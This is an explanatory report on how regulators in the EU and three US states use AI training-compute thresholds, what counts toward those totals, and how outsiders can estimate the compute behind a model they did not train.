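# Outside Estimates of AI Training Compute and Capabilities for Regulatory Compliance

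## Why regulators ask for training compute and capability figures

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic that computers perform to produce an AI model. Since 2024 the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws under which a developer's duties depend on that amount. In the European Union, they also depend on how capable the model is. Most developers know the compute figure or can get it, because they ran the chips or paid someone who did. A developer that built on another company's model may be unable to get it. An outsider may still be able to estimate it roughly from public facts, but how a regulator should use such an estimate is an open question.

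### A firm with a number missing

A hypothetical software firm in Lyon downloads a language model, trains it further on court records and sells the result. The model's developer released it for anyone to use but never disclosed how much computation went into it. The firm can work out from its chip records that its own training took 4×10^23 operations.

The firm now has to find out what duties it has under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies someone else's model takon the duties of a "provider", the Act's word for developer, if its own training used more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The firm therefore needs to know the original model's training compute, which it does not. If the original took 9×10^23 operations,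 the threshold is 3×10^23 and the firm is over it. If the original took 3×10^24, the threshold is 10^24 and the firm is well under it.

The Commission set a fixed threshold for modifiers who cannot be expected to know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it. The threshold is a third of 10^25 operations if the original belongs to the Act's top class, models "with systemic risk", and a third of 10^23 if it does not. The firm in Lyon is under the higher threshold, about 3.3×10^24, by a factor of eight, but over the lower one, about 3.3×10^22, by a factor of twelve. If the lower threshold applies, the firm must document its changes, summarise the data it added and keep a copyright policy for that data.

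An outside estimate is therefore worth money to this firm. If an outsider puts the original model's training compute at 3×10^24, the threshold rises to 10^24, thirty times the lower fallback, and the new duties no longer apply. The firm benefits from a high estimate of somebody else's model, whereas a company whose own model is close to a threshold would want a low estimate. The guidelines also leave it unclear whether a firm that could pay an outsider for an estimate still counts as one that "cannot estimate" the figure.

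### What the numbers count

A language model is a very long calculation containing adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer repeatedly runs data through the calculation, compares the output with the right answer, and adjusts the parameters slightly. Text enters the calculation as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each addition or multiplication is one floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total number of FLOP used in training. The laws concern this total, which is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, the unit chip makers use for speed.

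The European Commission gives the example of a language model trained for 370,000 chip-hours on H100 processors, which it calculates took 6.5×10^23 FLOP. At the same rate, 10^25 FLOP would take between five and six million chip-hours.

Fine-tuning, which the firm in Lyon did, is further training of a finished model on a smaller and usually more specialised dataset. A capability is something a model can do to a given standard, such as translating a contract or finding a flaw in a program. Researchers test capabilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

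### Why legislators settled on compute

A model belongs in the AI Act's top class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Training compute serves as evidence of these capabilities. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have them, though its developer may try to rebut the presumption.

Legal thresholds are hard to set directly in terms of capability. For the wider class of general-purpose models, the European Commission considers a precise list of capabilities and tasks infeasible because such models have so many uses. For the top class, the Commission accepts that the standard will shift over time. A model that matches the most advanced ones this year may be well behind them next year.

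A practical advantage of compute is that a company can roughly estimate the total before there is a model to test, because it has to reserve computing resources before a large training run starts. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) give this as one of four reasons for using compute as a regulatory trigger. They wrote as outside experts for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, and their views do not bind it.

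Regulators ask for training compute mainly because it tracks capability. Research on scaling laws, the statistical regularities that link a model's performance to the resources used to train it, has found that models trained with more compute tend to perform better. Compute also tracks cost, so a threshold applies to companies with large budgets and spares small ones. Outsiders can also check it, at least partly. An expert can review the calculation, and a company that rents out computing power can potentially confirm how much a customer used without seeing the customer's secrets. Because compute use leaves evidence outside the developer, outsiders also have some chance of estimating it themselves.

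Compute is also a better measure of training effort than model size, the obvious alternative. Processing each token takes more arithmetic in a larger model, so total compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens. Among the anonymous examples in the guidelines, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens took 7.5×10^22 FLOP, while another with 600 million parameters and 36 trillion tokens took 1.3×10^23. A rule based on size would rank the first model above the second, even though the second took more compute to train.

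### How good a proxy is it?

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. Better data and better techniques, some of them applied after the main training run, let a small model outperform a larger, older one. A threshold set at a fixed number of operations can therefore cover the older model and miss the more capable new one.

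Erben and colleagues, writing a year later, concede much of this. As algorithms improve, the same amount of compute produces more capable models. They write that the link between pre-training compute (the compute of the first, largest training run) and capability has weakened for several reasons. Some models improve by using more compute when they answer, which a training total does not include. Others learn from synthetic data that another model generated, or from playing against themselves. Developers also update models so often that it is hard to tell a new model from a revised one.

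They still defend the threshold as the best proxy available before a model is deployed, because the alternatives do worse on the qualities a regulator needs. But they argue that it should only pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any given time for regulators to examine more closely, rather than track a fixed level of capability over the years.

This is a reasonable answer to Hooker, but it is also a large concession, because it uses compute to decide whom to examine and no longer treats it as much of a guide to what the examination will find. It also fits poorly with the laws as written, because a fixed threshold will not keep picking out the top 20. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, a 2026 law-firm summary, cites projections that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If those projections are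 right, the threshold will have to rise regularly to do what the JRC's experts want.

EU law leaves some room to correct for compute being an imperfect proxy for capability. The Commission can change the 10^25 figure by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. It can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the leading models. The three American states rely more heavily on the proxy. According to Mondaq, their compute figure is part of the definition of a "frontier model", so a highly capable model trained with 9×10^25 operations falls outside it.

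### The thresholds and what they trigger

The lower EU figure, 10^23 FLOP, is an indicative criterion from the Commission's guidelines, not from the Act. A model trained with more compute than this probably counts as a general-purpose model if it can generate text, speech, images from text or video from text. Its provider then has to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, maintain a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A system that only transcribes speech does not count even at 10^24 FLOP, and a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can still count if it is unusually versatile.

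The Commission based this number on the compute typically used to train models with around a billion parameters. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* records that the Commission's draft had proposed a figure ten times lower. The Commission raised it after deciding that some of its reference models, which academic groups and research non-profits had trained purely for research, were unrepresentative.

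Outside estimates already play an informal part in this. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models from the outside, counted at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might be. For more than a third of the 327 candidates, even a specialist could not tell whether the model exceeded the threshold.

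Developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP have heavier duties. They must notify the European Commission, test the model by recognised methods (including deliberate attacks on it), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission's *General FAQ* adds that openly licensed models lose their exemptions above this threshold. A company that releases its model under a genuinely free licence may skip the technical documentation only if the model is below the threshold.

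Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by evaluating models, restricting their access to the market and fining a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Three weeks later the AI Office, the Commission's unit for this law, sent its first formal requests for information. According to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the requests show that the office expects companies to have already checked whether they meet the criteria for either class.

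The EU also amended the AI Act in 2026, mainly to give companies more time to comply with the rules on high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or medical devices. The amendment does not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* dates the guidelines to 18 July 2026, but the year is probably a mistake rather than a sign of a new edition, because the 2025 text is also dated 18 July.

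The American laws set a higher threshold, 10^26 operations. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, New York enacted its RAISE Act that December, and Illinois enacted SB 315 on 6 July 2026. All three require transparency reports, safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protection. In Illinois, the heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* explains, and most of those duties don't take effect until January 2028.

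| Rule | Figure | What follows above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | 10^23 FLOP, plus the ability to generate language, images or video | Probable status as a general-purpose model; documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content |
| EU guidelines, modified models | One third of the original model's training compute | The modifier takes on a provider's duties |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 FLOP, cumulative | Presumption of high-impact capabilities; notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security |
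| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Transparency reports, safety framework, incident reports, whistleblower protection |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | The same four kinds of duty |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 operations; heaviest duties above $500 million in revenue | The same four kinds of duty, plus a yearly independent audit |

Comparisons of US and EU compute thresholds are often wrong. The EU's 10^25 threshold applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, but Mondaq, for example, compares it with the US states' 10^26 as if it applied to all general-purpose models. The EU's lowest threshold is 10^23, a thousandth of the states' figure, so a developer with no obligations in Illinois may have substantial ones in the EU.

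### Who has to produce the figure

In the EU, the developer should estimate the total compute a model will take before the main training run starts. If the estimate passes 10^25 FLOP, the developer must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the developer learns that it will. If the estimate falls short, the developer has to keep tracking its actual compute use during and after training, because later work on the model can push the total over the threshold.

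The notification has to contain the estimate, to two significant figures (the European Commission gives 2.3×10^25 as an example), and a description of the method, including any approximations made where precise information was missing. Two figures are slightly more precise than the Commission's accepted error margin of 30% justifies, since a reported 2.3×10^25 could be anything from 1.6×10^25 to 3.0×10^25. The description of the method is more useful than the estimate because it allows someone else to redo the calculation.

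A developer that does not notify the Commission risks a fine, and the Commission can still designate the model as having systemic risk. The firm in Lyon could also have to notify. If its base model had systemic risk and the compute for its own training exceeded the one-third threshold, the presumption would apply to the modified model too, and the firm would have two weeks to notify the Commission.

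The American acts seem to work differently. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* tabulates the duties under SB 315, which do not include filing a compute figure. The figure determines which developers the law covers, and each developer has to work out for itself whether it is covered. A company that wrongly concludes in good faith that it is not covered may never have written the figure down for anyone.

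An outsider's estimate has no formal status under these rules. The EU guidelines let a developer use any method that, in its own "best judgement", gives a result accurate within the permitted margin. The developer could presumably adopt an outsider's number, but it would then be responsible for that number. The Act's scientific panel can send the Commission a "qualified alert" about a model, and companies that build on a model can file a complaint against its provider, but neither route obliges the Commission to accept an outsider's figure. Summaries of the three American acts describe no comparable routes, and the Illinois audits concern a developer's compliance with its safety duties.

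Outside estimators also have no official standard to follow. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested technical standards for general-purpose models.

### Measuring, estimating, checking, deciding

People use these words loosely, and some of the disagreement about outside figures comes from that.

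Measuring means counting what happened, using records made at the time. The firm in Lyon can measure its own fine-tuning only approximately, because chip records usually give hours, and converting hours into operations requires an assumption about how close to top speed the chips ran. In its H100 example, the Commission assumed 50% of top speed.

Estimating means inferring a quantity from indirect evidence. The firm, or an outsider it hires, has to do this for the original model. Developers also estimate, because any figure a developer gives before training is finished is an estimate, however good its access.

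An auditor checks whether the evidence supports a figure that someone else has produced. That isn't possible for the model in Lyon because its maker never released a figure. A person who supplies the missing figure and then certifies it is checking their own work, whatever the certificate is called.

Only the Commission can enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose models, and it can sometimes decide well with an imprecise estimate. Suppose a firm used 4×10^23 FLOP to modify a model, and the threshold is one third of the original model's training compute. If an outside estimate puts the original between 2×10^24 and 5×10^24 FLOP, the threshold is at least about 6.7×10^23, so the firm is below it anywhere in that range. If the estimate instead runs from 6×10^23 to 3×10^24, the threshold could be anywhere from 2×10^23 to 10^24. The firm's figure falls within that range, so the Commission needs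 a rule about whom the uncertainty counts against.

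## What must be counted, and what a developer may be unable to supply

Two developers with perfect records of identical training runs can report different totals because one counts work that the other leaves out. Better measurement would not reduce the difference, so a regulation has to define what counts before it sets any rule about uncertainty.

The EU's counting rules are in an annex to the Commission's guidelines, and the latest version appears to be that of 18 July 2025. It is the only version on the official download page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), although the law firm Mayer Brown, in *EU AI Act News* (2026), also gives 28 April 2026 as a date for the guidelines. The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation of the Act. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the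 Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a developer that counts differently is taking a risk.

### Two totals under one name

The European Commission uses "training compute" for two totals. For a model without systemic risk, it means the compute that directly contributed to updating the model's parameters. For a model with systemic risk, it means the cumulative total, which also includes compute used for other work that made the model more capable, such as generating training data. A developer also has to use the cumulative total to determine whether its model belongs in the systemic-risk class. In practice, the narrow count is compared with the 10^23 threshold and the cumulative count with the 10^25 threshold.

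For the one-third rule, the right count depends on the original model's class, so even a careful outsider can estimate the wrong total. Suppose the Lyon firm's base model took 9×10^23 FLOP in parameter updates, and its developer used another 6×10^23 to generate private training text. The model is not in the top class, so the narrow count applies, which excludes the generated text. A third of 9×10^23 is 3×10^23, and the firm used 4×10^23, so it is over the threshold. An estimator who included the generated text would get a total of 1.5×10^24 and a threshold of 5×10^23, and would wrongly tell the firm that it had no new duties.

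### What goes into the cumulative total

The European Commission considers it infeasible to list everything that counts, because training methods vary widely and change quickly. Its general rule is to count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The Commission gives examples of what belongs in the total and what a developer may leave out, and warns that the exclusions may change.

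| Work | Part of the cumulative total? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer then discards | Yes |
| Training weights that the developer merges into the model or uses as its starting point | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the parent model used in distillation | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as reward models | No |
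| Evaluations and red-teaming | No |
| Research that helps only through what the staff learn from it, including failed experiments in making synthetic data | No |
| Recomputing intermediate results to save memory | No |

Weights are the values of a model's parameters after training. In distillation, a developer trains one model to imitate the outputs of another, usually larger, "parent" model. A reward model scores answers during training so that the main model can learn to give answers that score well. Red-teaming means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Recomputation saves memory by discarding intermediate results and calculating them again when they are needed. Chip records include these repeated calculations, so a developer that counts compute from those records may have to subtract the repeated work.

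All operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision. Chips can work faster with shorter, less exact numbers, so a developer that switches to them may finish sooner and pay less, but the switch does not reduce its total operation count.

Most of the table is easy to apply, but synthetic data is an exception. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. The compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed them all to find the best 10. But if an experiment in generating data fails and the developer discards the results, none of its compute counts, since data that never reached the model can't have taught it anything. Keeping even one sample in a hundred can therefore bring the whole batch into the total. Computer logs usually record only that a batch ran, so a reviewer also needs to know what happened to the output to apply the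 rule.

The Commission excludes publicly accessible synthetic data from the count because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public data. Under this rule, a developer could apparently lower its total by publishing a dataset it had generated. The Commission doesn't give a date by which the data must be public.

The rules for counting compute can treat two very similar distilled models differently. Suppose a developer trains a large model with 2×10^25 FLOP and then makes two small ones, training the first from scratch on the large model's outputs and building the second from a cut-down copy of its weights. For the first, the developer leaves out the 2×10^25 and counts only the new training and the compute used to generate any private outputs. For the second, the annex's wording seems to require including the full 2×10^25. The two models could be the same size and equally capable,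 but the Act would presume that only the second had high-impact capabilities.

Reinforcement learning is harder to classify. A model produces many answers, a scoring system rates them, and the developer adjusts the model towards the better ones. Producing the answers resembles generating private synthetic data, so it probably counts towards the cumulative total. Training the scoring model does not. The Commission does not address the compute used to run the scoring model, although the general rule suggests that it counts. For the narrow total, it is unclear whether producing an answer "directly" contributes to a parameter update. Erben and colleagues point out that newer methods such as self-play rely heavily on the computation a model does when it answers, so the interpretation of "directly" could change the narrow total considerably for models trained this way.

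### One model, three totals

A hypothetical developer uses 6×10^24 FLOP to pre-train a model and merges in the weights of another model, which took 3×10^24 FLOP to train. Part of the developer's training text is private synthetic data, which took 2×10^24 FLOP to generate.

Under the Commission's rules, all three amounts count. Erben and colleagues recommend starting instead from a definition that covers all computation that directly contributes to parameter updates in the deployed model, with specific exclusions where clear criteria exist. Generating text doesn't update any parameters, so a literal reading of this definition excludes the compute used to generate the synthetic data.

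Merging can lower the total further. To merge two models, a developer averages or otherwise combines their weights. The result is not obviously as capable as a single model trained with the combined compute, so an estimator might count only the larger component.

| Counting rule | Own pre-training | Merged weights | Private synthetic data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's annex | 6×10^24 | 3×10^24 | 2×10^24 | 1.1×10^25 |
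| Parameter updates only | 6×10^24 | 3×10^24 | left out | 9×10^24 |
| Parameter updates, largest component only | 6×10^24 | left out | left out | 6×10^24 |

Only the first of these three totals would require the developer to notify the Commission. The highest total is nearly twice the lowest, a larger difference than the EU's 30% error margin allows.

If only the largest component of a merged model counted, a developer could train two models separately, each just under the threshold, and merge them without crossing it. The Commission prevents this by adding up the compute used for all the components, but careless adding can count the same work twice. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 5×10^24 FLOP, makes two specialised versions of it with 2×10^23 each, and merges the two. Each version's total, including the base model, is 5.2×10^24, and adding these gives 1.04×10^25, which is over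 the threshold. But the training took only 5.4×10^24 FLOP in total. The Commission doesn't discuss models with a shared ancestor. The sensible reading is surely that each operation counts once, but an outsider who has only the published totals for the two versions could easily count the base model twice.

California's definition, in SB 53, leaves more unspecified. It counts integer as well as floating-point operations, and it includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications that the developer makes to an earlier model. It does not mention synthetic data or merging. If every amount in the invented example were ten times larger, the total could be 1.1×10^26, 9×10^25 or 6×10^25. Only the first exceeds California's threshold of 10^26, so whether the law covered the developer would depend on a question that the definition doesn't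 answer.

A shared methodology therefore has to specify what counts before anyone calculates the estimate. Otherwise, an estimator who has seen the components can choose the rule that produces the answer the client wants.

### Why a figure goes missing

Even when the rules on what to count are settled, a developer may not report one of the required amounts. It may have no way of knowing the amount, it may have been able to know but kept no record, or it may know and refuse to say. A regulator has good reason to treat these cases differently, although they can look the same from outside.

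The firm in Lyon can't know its base model's training compute because the original developer won't disclose it. EU law is partly responsible. Developers have to keep technical documentation for the authorities, and the European Commission lists computational resources among the things it must cover. They also have to write separate documentation for companies that build on the model. The Commission's list for that document includes the model's architecture and parameters but not its computational resources, so the firm could learn the model's size without learning its training compute.

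It may not even get that document. Developers of freely licensed models without systemic risk may be exempt from writing either document, and developers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The AI Office has opened a reporting channel for companies that build on other firms' models, according to Mätzler, but a complaint is unlikely to produce a figure that the developer had no duty to share.

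A developer could close the gap by publishing a single figure, the number of chip-hours used in training. For two of the eight models in its annex, the European Commission used the chip-hour count from the model card, the information sheet that developers publish with a model. A paying customer could ask for this figure in its contract, but a company that downloads a free model can do little except choose a different one.

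If the base model is above 10^25 FLOP, the Commission may already have a figure for its training compute, because the developer has to include it in the notification. Developers send these notifications through EU SEND, which keeps the information confidential, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The Commission can also demand documents from the developer under Article 91 of the Act, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. A modifier might therefore pay an outsider to estimate a number the Commission already has. Confidentiality may stop the Commission from sharing that number with the modifier, but the Commission could still compare the estimate with it.

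Some developers buy training text by sending prompts to another company's model and keeping the answers. If the text is private, the compute used to generate it counts toward the cumulative total, and the Commission makes no exception for text from someone else's model. The buyer can't know how much compute that was, because the supplier ran the model on its own computers and may keep the model's size secret. But the buyer can record how many tokens it sent and received, including those in answers it discarded.

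With that record, the buyer can often show that the missing amount is too small to matter. A model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token it processes. If the supplier's model has 100 billion parameters and the buyer used 100 billion tokens, generating the data took about 2×10^22 FLOP, or 0.2% of the 10^25 threshold. Even if the model were ten times larger, the share would be only 2%. The buyer can leave the exact figure unknown if its other training came to 5×10^24 FLOP, but not if it came to 9.9×10^24.

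A developer may be unable to supply a figure it could once have calculated, because it did not keep the logs. Logs are easily lost when the count covers years of work, as it can. The European Commission treats everything the original developer does to a model after the start of the large pre-training run as part of the same model's life, so a new version number does not reset the total. A company that has updated a model every month for two years needs records from before the first update, possibly made by people who have since left.

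For each run, a developer would need to record the type and number of chips, the start and end times, the numerical precision, the number of tokens and the purpose. It would also need to record how much synthetic data it generated, since the files it kept won't show how much it discarded. Invoices are a useful backup. At the rate in the Commission's H100 example, a model near 10^25 FLOP takes millions of chip-hours, which someone has to pay for, so a developer's claim to have no trace of such a run deserves some scepticism.

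The Commission does not require developers to retrain models that were on the market before August 2025 if information about the training data is missing or would be disproportionately hard to retrieve, provided they disclose and justify the gap. It offers no equivalent concession for lost compute records.

**Shared or decentralised hardware.** A university cluster may run several projects on the same machines, and a volunteer project may spread one training run over computers in many countries. Each participant sees only its own share of the compute. Under the guidelines, the provider of a consortium's model is usually the coordinator, which must report a figure it may never have collected. In most cases, the missing figure is a record-keeping failure that the coordinator could have prevented by requiring a usage report from every participant.

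Some of the compute may be impossible to count afterwards. When a volunteer's computer drops out halfway through a step, the project may lose that work without having logged it. It is also unclear whether lost work counts. It didn't update the final model, but neither did the discarded samples in the Commission's example. A coordinator can avoid much of this difficulty by counting the tokens used to train the model, which it probably knows, instead of the hours on other people's machines.

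**Unfinished training.** Nobody, including the developer, can know a run's total compute before it ends, but the developer can produce its training plan, its compute budget and a running count of compute used. These records also show when the plan changed. A developer that budgeted 8×10^24 FLOP and later decided to extend the run by half should have known that day that the total would reach 1.2×10^25 FLOP.

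**Missing evaluations**
A developer may have every compute record and still be unable to describe what its model can do. None of the three explanations fits this case well, because the evaluation results do not exist yet and the developer lacks the staff or equipment to produce them. This matters most to a developer whose training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP and who wants to argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities. The European Commission expects such a developer to submit the capability information it has, which can include actual or forecast benchmark results, and puts the burden of proof on the developer.

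A developer can hire an outside evaluator, but the Commission acknowledges that the market for external evaluators is still developing and that their methods may at first be inconsistent. On its own, the developer can keep an exact copy of the model as released, together with its settings and the tools it had access to. Without that copy, an evaluator who arrives six months later may be testing a different model.

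Refusal is the hardest of these to deal with, because a developer that is withholding a figure has an incentive to claim that it can't know it. Mondaq reports that the AI Office sent its first requests for information to companies including more than 30 that had neither published detailed summaries of their training content nor taken part in its informal compliance talks. When companies don't publish summaries that the law requires, there is no reason to expect them to volunteer figures that they are allowed to keep private.

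### The one-third rule when the original is undisclosed

The European Commission foresaw one of these gaps, that a modifier may not know the original model's compute. Its threshold for modifiers is relative to the original model's compute because the same change takes more compute on a larger model. A fixed threshold would catch light changes to large models and miss heavy changes to small ones. The Commission accepts that few modifications may currently reach a third of the original's compute, and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

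artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* argues that the compute threshold may be hard to measure, especially for downstream companies, and that some modifications use little compute but can significantly affect a model and its risks. An outside estimate could help with the first problem but not the second, because even an accurate estimate of the compute used for such a modification would be below the threshold.

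A modifier that can't know or estimate the original model's compute uses a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3×10^24) if the original is in the top class, and a third of 10^23 (about 3.3×10^22) if it is another general-purpose model. These fallback figures are cautious because they are usually lower than a third of the original's true compute. A model that is in the top class because of its compute took more than 10^25 FLOP, and most other general-purpose models took more than 10^23.

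An outside estimate can change a large modifier's obligations. Suppose a company uses 5×10^24 FLOP to modify a systemic-risk model whose training compute is undisclosed. That exceeds the fallback threshold of 3.3×10^24, so the company would have to notify the Commission and take on the duties for systemic-risk models. If an outsider estimates that the original model took 3×10^25, the threshold becomes 10^25, twice what the company used. The company doesn't need an exact figure, since convincing evidence that the original took more than 1.5×10^25 would be enough.

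Like the firm in Lyon, the company gains from a high estimate and gains nothing by pretending that it can't make one. If a modification is below the fallback, it is usually below the true threshold too. If it is above the fallback, a modifier that claims ignorance still has the duties. There are exceptions at the bottom of each class. For example, the Commission can designate a model trained with 6×10^24 FLOP as having systemic risk. The true threshold would then be a third of that, or 2×10^24. A modifier that used 2.5×10^24 would be above this threshold but below the fallback, so it would do better not to know the original model's compute. Usually, though, the Commission should worry more about inflated estimates than about false claims of ignorance.

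A high estimate can also backfire. Under the annex, a model built on existing weights includes the compute that trained them. The Commission's section on modifiers discusses only originals that are already in the top class, but the annex seems to apply to smaller ones too. Suppose a company uses 3×10^24 FLOP to modify a smaller original:

- If the original took 5×10^24, the company is over the one-third threshold and takes on the ordinary duties of a provider.
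- If it took 8×10^24, the company is still over the threshold, and the combined total is 1.1×10^25, so the Act presumes that the modified model has high-impact capabilities.
- If it took 9.5×10^24, a third is about 3.2×10^24, and the company has no provider duties at all.

An error of about 20% in the estimate could move this company from the heaviest duties to none. The middle estimate is the worst for the company, so a reviewer can't assume that every modifier wants the highest possible estimate.

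The European Commission doesn't say whether a modifier still counts as unable to estimate training compute when an outsider could do it. After the words "cannot estimate it", the Commission refers to the annex, which sets out the counting rules and two methods of calculation. One method uses the chips and their running time, and the other uses the model's size and the amount of training data. This suggests one reasonable reading, that a modifier can't estimate training compute if it has no way of getting the inputs for either method. On this reading, a modifier can't claim to be unable if an outsider has found the number of training tokens in a technical paper, since the modifier could have read the paper too. The modifier could still make that claim if the outsider can only guess from the model's test scores.

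Cost is a reason to read the words less strictly for small firms. The Lyon firm might have to spend more on an estimate than on documenting its changes and summarising its data. The argument is much weaker for a company that used 5×10^24 FLOP, which is about 2.8 million chip-hours at the rate in the Commission's H100 example. A company that could pay for that much compute can probably pay for an estimate. A fair rule would expect more effort from the larger modifier, but the guidelines contain no such distinction.

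The fallback also depends on the class of the original model, which the modifier may not know. The fallback figure for one class is a hundred times the figure for the other. If the original's developer has disclosed nothing, the modifier has to estimate whether training the model took more than 10^25 FLOP. It may need an outsider's help to do this, even though the fallback is meant for modifiers who can't estimate compute.

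### Who is writing a common method

The Commission's annex is the closest thing to an official method. It gives developers a general rule, examples and a choice of calculations. This is sensible for companies that know their own training runs, but outsiders need more detail because they can't resolve an unclear rule by asking what the developer did and why. The annex doesn't settle how to treat shared ancestor models, lost work, answers produced during reinforcement learning, or data that becomes public late.

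Erben and colleagues drafted model guidance on measuring compute, including the documentation a developer should keep. Several companies had recently released reasoning models, but only the Chinese company DeepSeek had shared details of its training methods or how it divided up its compute. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that much of their guidance therefore rests on limited data and informal conversations with employees of AI companies. They also write that their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier.

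The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, has published a brief on measuring training compute. The Forum's members know more about training runs than any regulator does, but they have a stake in what gets counted. The brief doesn't bind the Commission.

The standards bodies have made less progress. artificialintelligenceact.eu lists the lack of official standards from CEN and CENELEC, which write European standards, among the problems that modifiers face. The Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models, so the two bodies have had no formal reason to start on them. Their international counterparts, ISO and IEC, have published ISO/IEC 42001, but it covers how an organisation manages its AI work and doesn't set rules for counting operations. The European Commission says only that the AI Office will, if necessary, work towards a common approach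 to capability testing for external evaluators.

The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the draft and final guidelines, notes that further changes to the rules are likely as technology develops. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that the Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of the compute threshold, though it relies on a news report about an internal note. Such a review might change only the threshold or only the rules for counting compute.

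Until the method is settled, an estimator can protect its estimate against rule changes by stating which version of the rules it used and listing each component separately. In the invented example, it would report 6×10^24 for pre-training, 3×10^24 for merged weights and 2×10^24 for synthetic data, along with the total. If the Commission later decides not to count synthetic data, it can subtract that figure without commissioning a new estimate.

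## Estimating training compute from outside the developer

After deciding which work counts, the next step is to estimate the compute used for each part, usually by multiplying a few figures from the training run. An outsider who lacks those figures can sometimes use a cloud company's records, electricity meter readings or the model's test scores instead, but the estimate gets rougher the further the evidence is from the developer's own logs.

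| Method | Inputs | Who has them | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip time | Number of chips, running time, peak speed, utilisation | The developer | Small with good logs; a factor of about 1.7 either way if utilisation could be anything from 20% to 60% |
| Operation count | Parameters, training tokens | The developer; anyone can read the parameter count of an openly released model | A few per cent for a simple model with known inputs; otherwise as large as the error in the guessed tokens |
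| Cloud records | Chips rented, hours billed | The cloud company | Mainly an upper limit |
| Electricity | Energy used, type of chip | The developer or data-centre operator | The chip-time error plus the error in converting energy to hours |
| Benchmark scores | Scores, and other models whose compute is known | Anyone | Often a factor of several |

### Counting chip time

The hardware-based formula multiplies four quantities:

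C = N · L · H · U

Training compute can be estimated as N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L is the running time in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U is the utilisation, the average share of that peak the chips achieved. The European Commission applies this formula to an image model that took 200,000 chip-hours on A100s, an older NVIDIA chip. With a peak of 3×10^14 FLOP per second and 50% utilisation, the total is 200,000 × 3,600 × 3×10^14 × 0.5, or about 10^23 FLOP. If the number of chips changed during the run, the developer calculates each period separately and adds the results.

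Chip makers publish different peak speeds for different number formats, and it is easy to pick the wrong one. According to NVIDIA, an H100 peaks at 989 trillion FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion with 8-bit numbers, so a wrong guess about the format doubles or halves the estimate. When jobs in different formats share a chip, the logs don't separate them. Erben and colleagues advise assuming the shortest format, and so the highest peak, which is cautious when checking whether a model itself passes 10^25 FLOP. But when a modifier's compute is compared with one-third of the original model's, overestimating the original's compute raises the threshold and may wrongly leave the modifier below it.

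Utilisation is the hardest input to get. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, and Erben and colleagues put the usual range for language models at 20% to 60%. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* lists 25% for OpenAI's GPT-3 and 56.5% for Google's LaMDA, among other cases, and suggests assuming 30% for large language models. The Commission assumes 50%. In its example of 370,000 H100 hours, assuming 30% instead would lower the total from 6.5×10^23 to about 4×10^23 FLOP. Few published figures are available to settle such differences, and Epoch AI had utilisation estimates for only 22 models when it analysed what drives the growth of training compute.

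Even frequent hardware failures can have little effect on utilisation. A chip failed about every three hours while Meta trained Llama 3, and Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that this lowered utilisation by about 1%.

Chip time covers everything that ran on the machines, whatever the training method. This breadth helps when the method is unusual, but it makes it hard to subtract work that the law excludes. Chip time also misses anything that ran on someone else's computers, such as the generation of text bought from another company's model.

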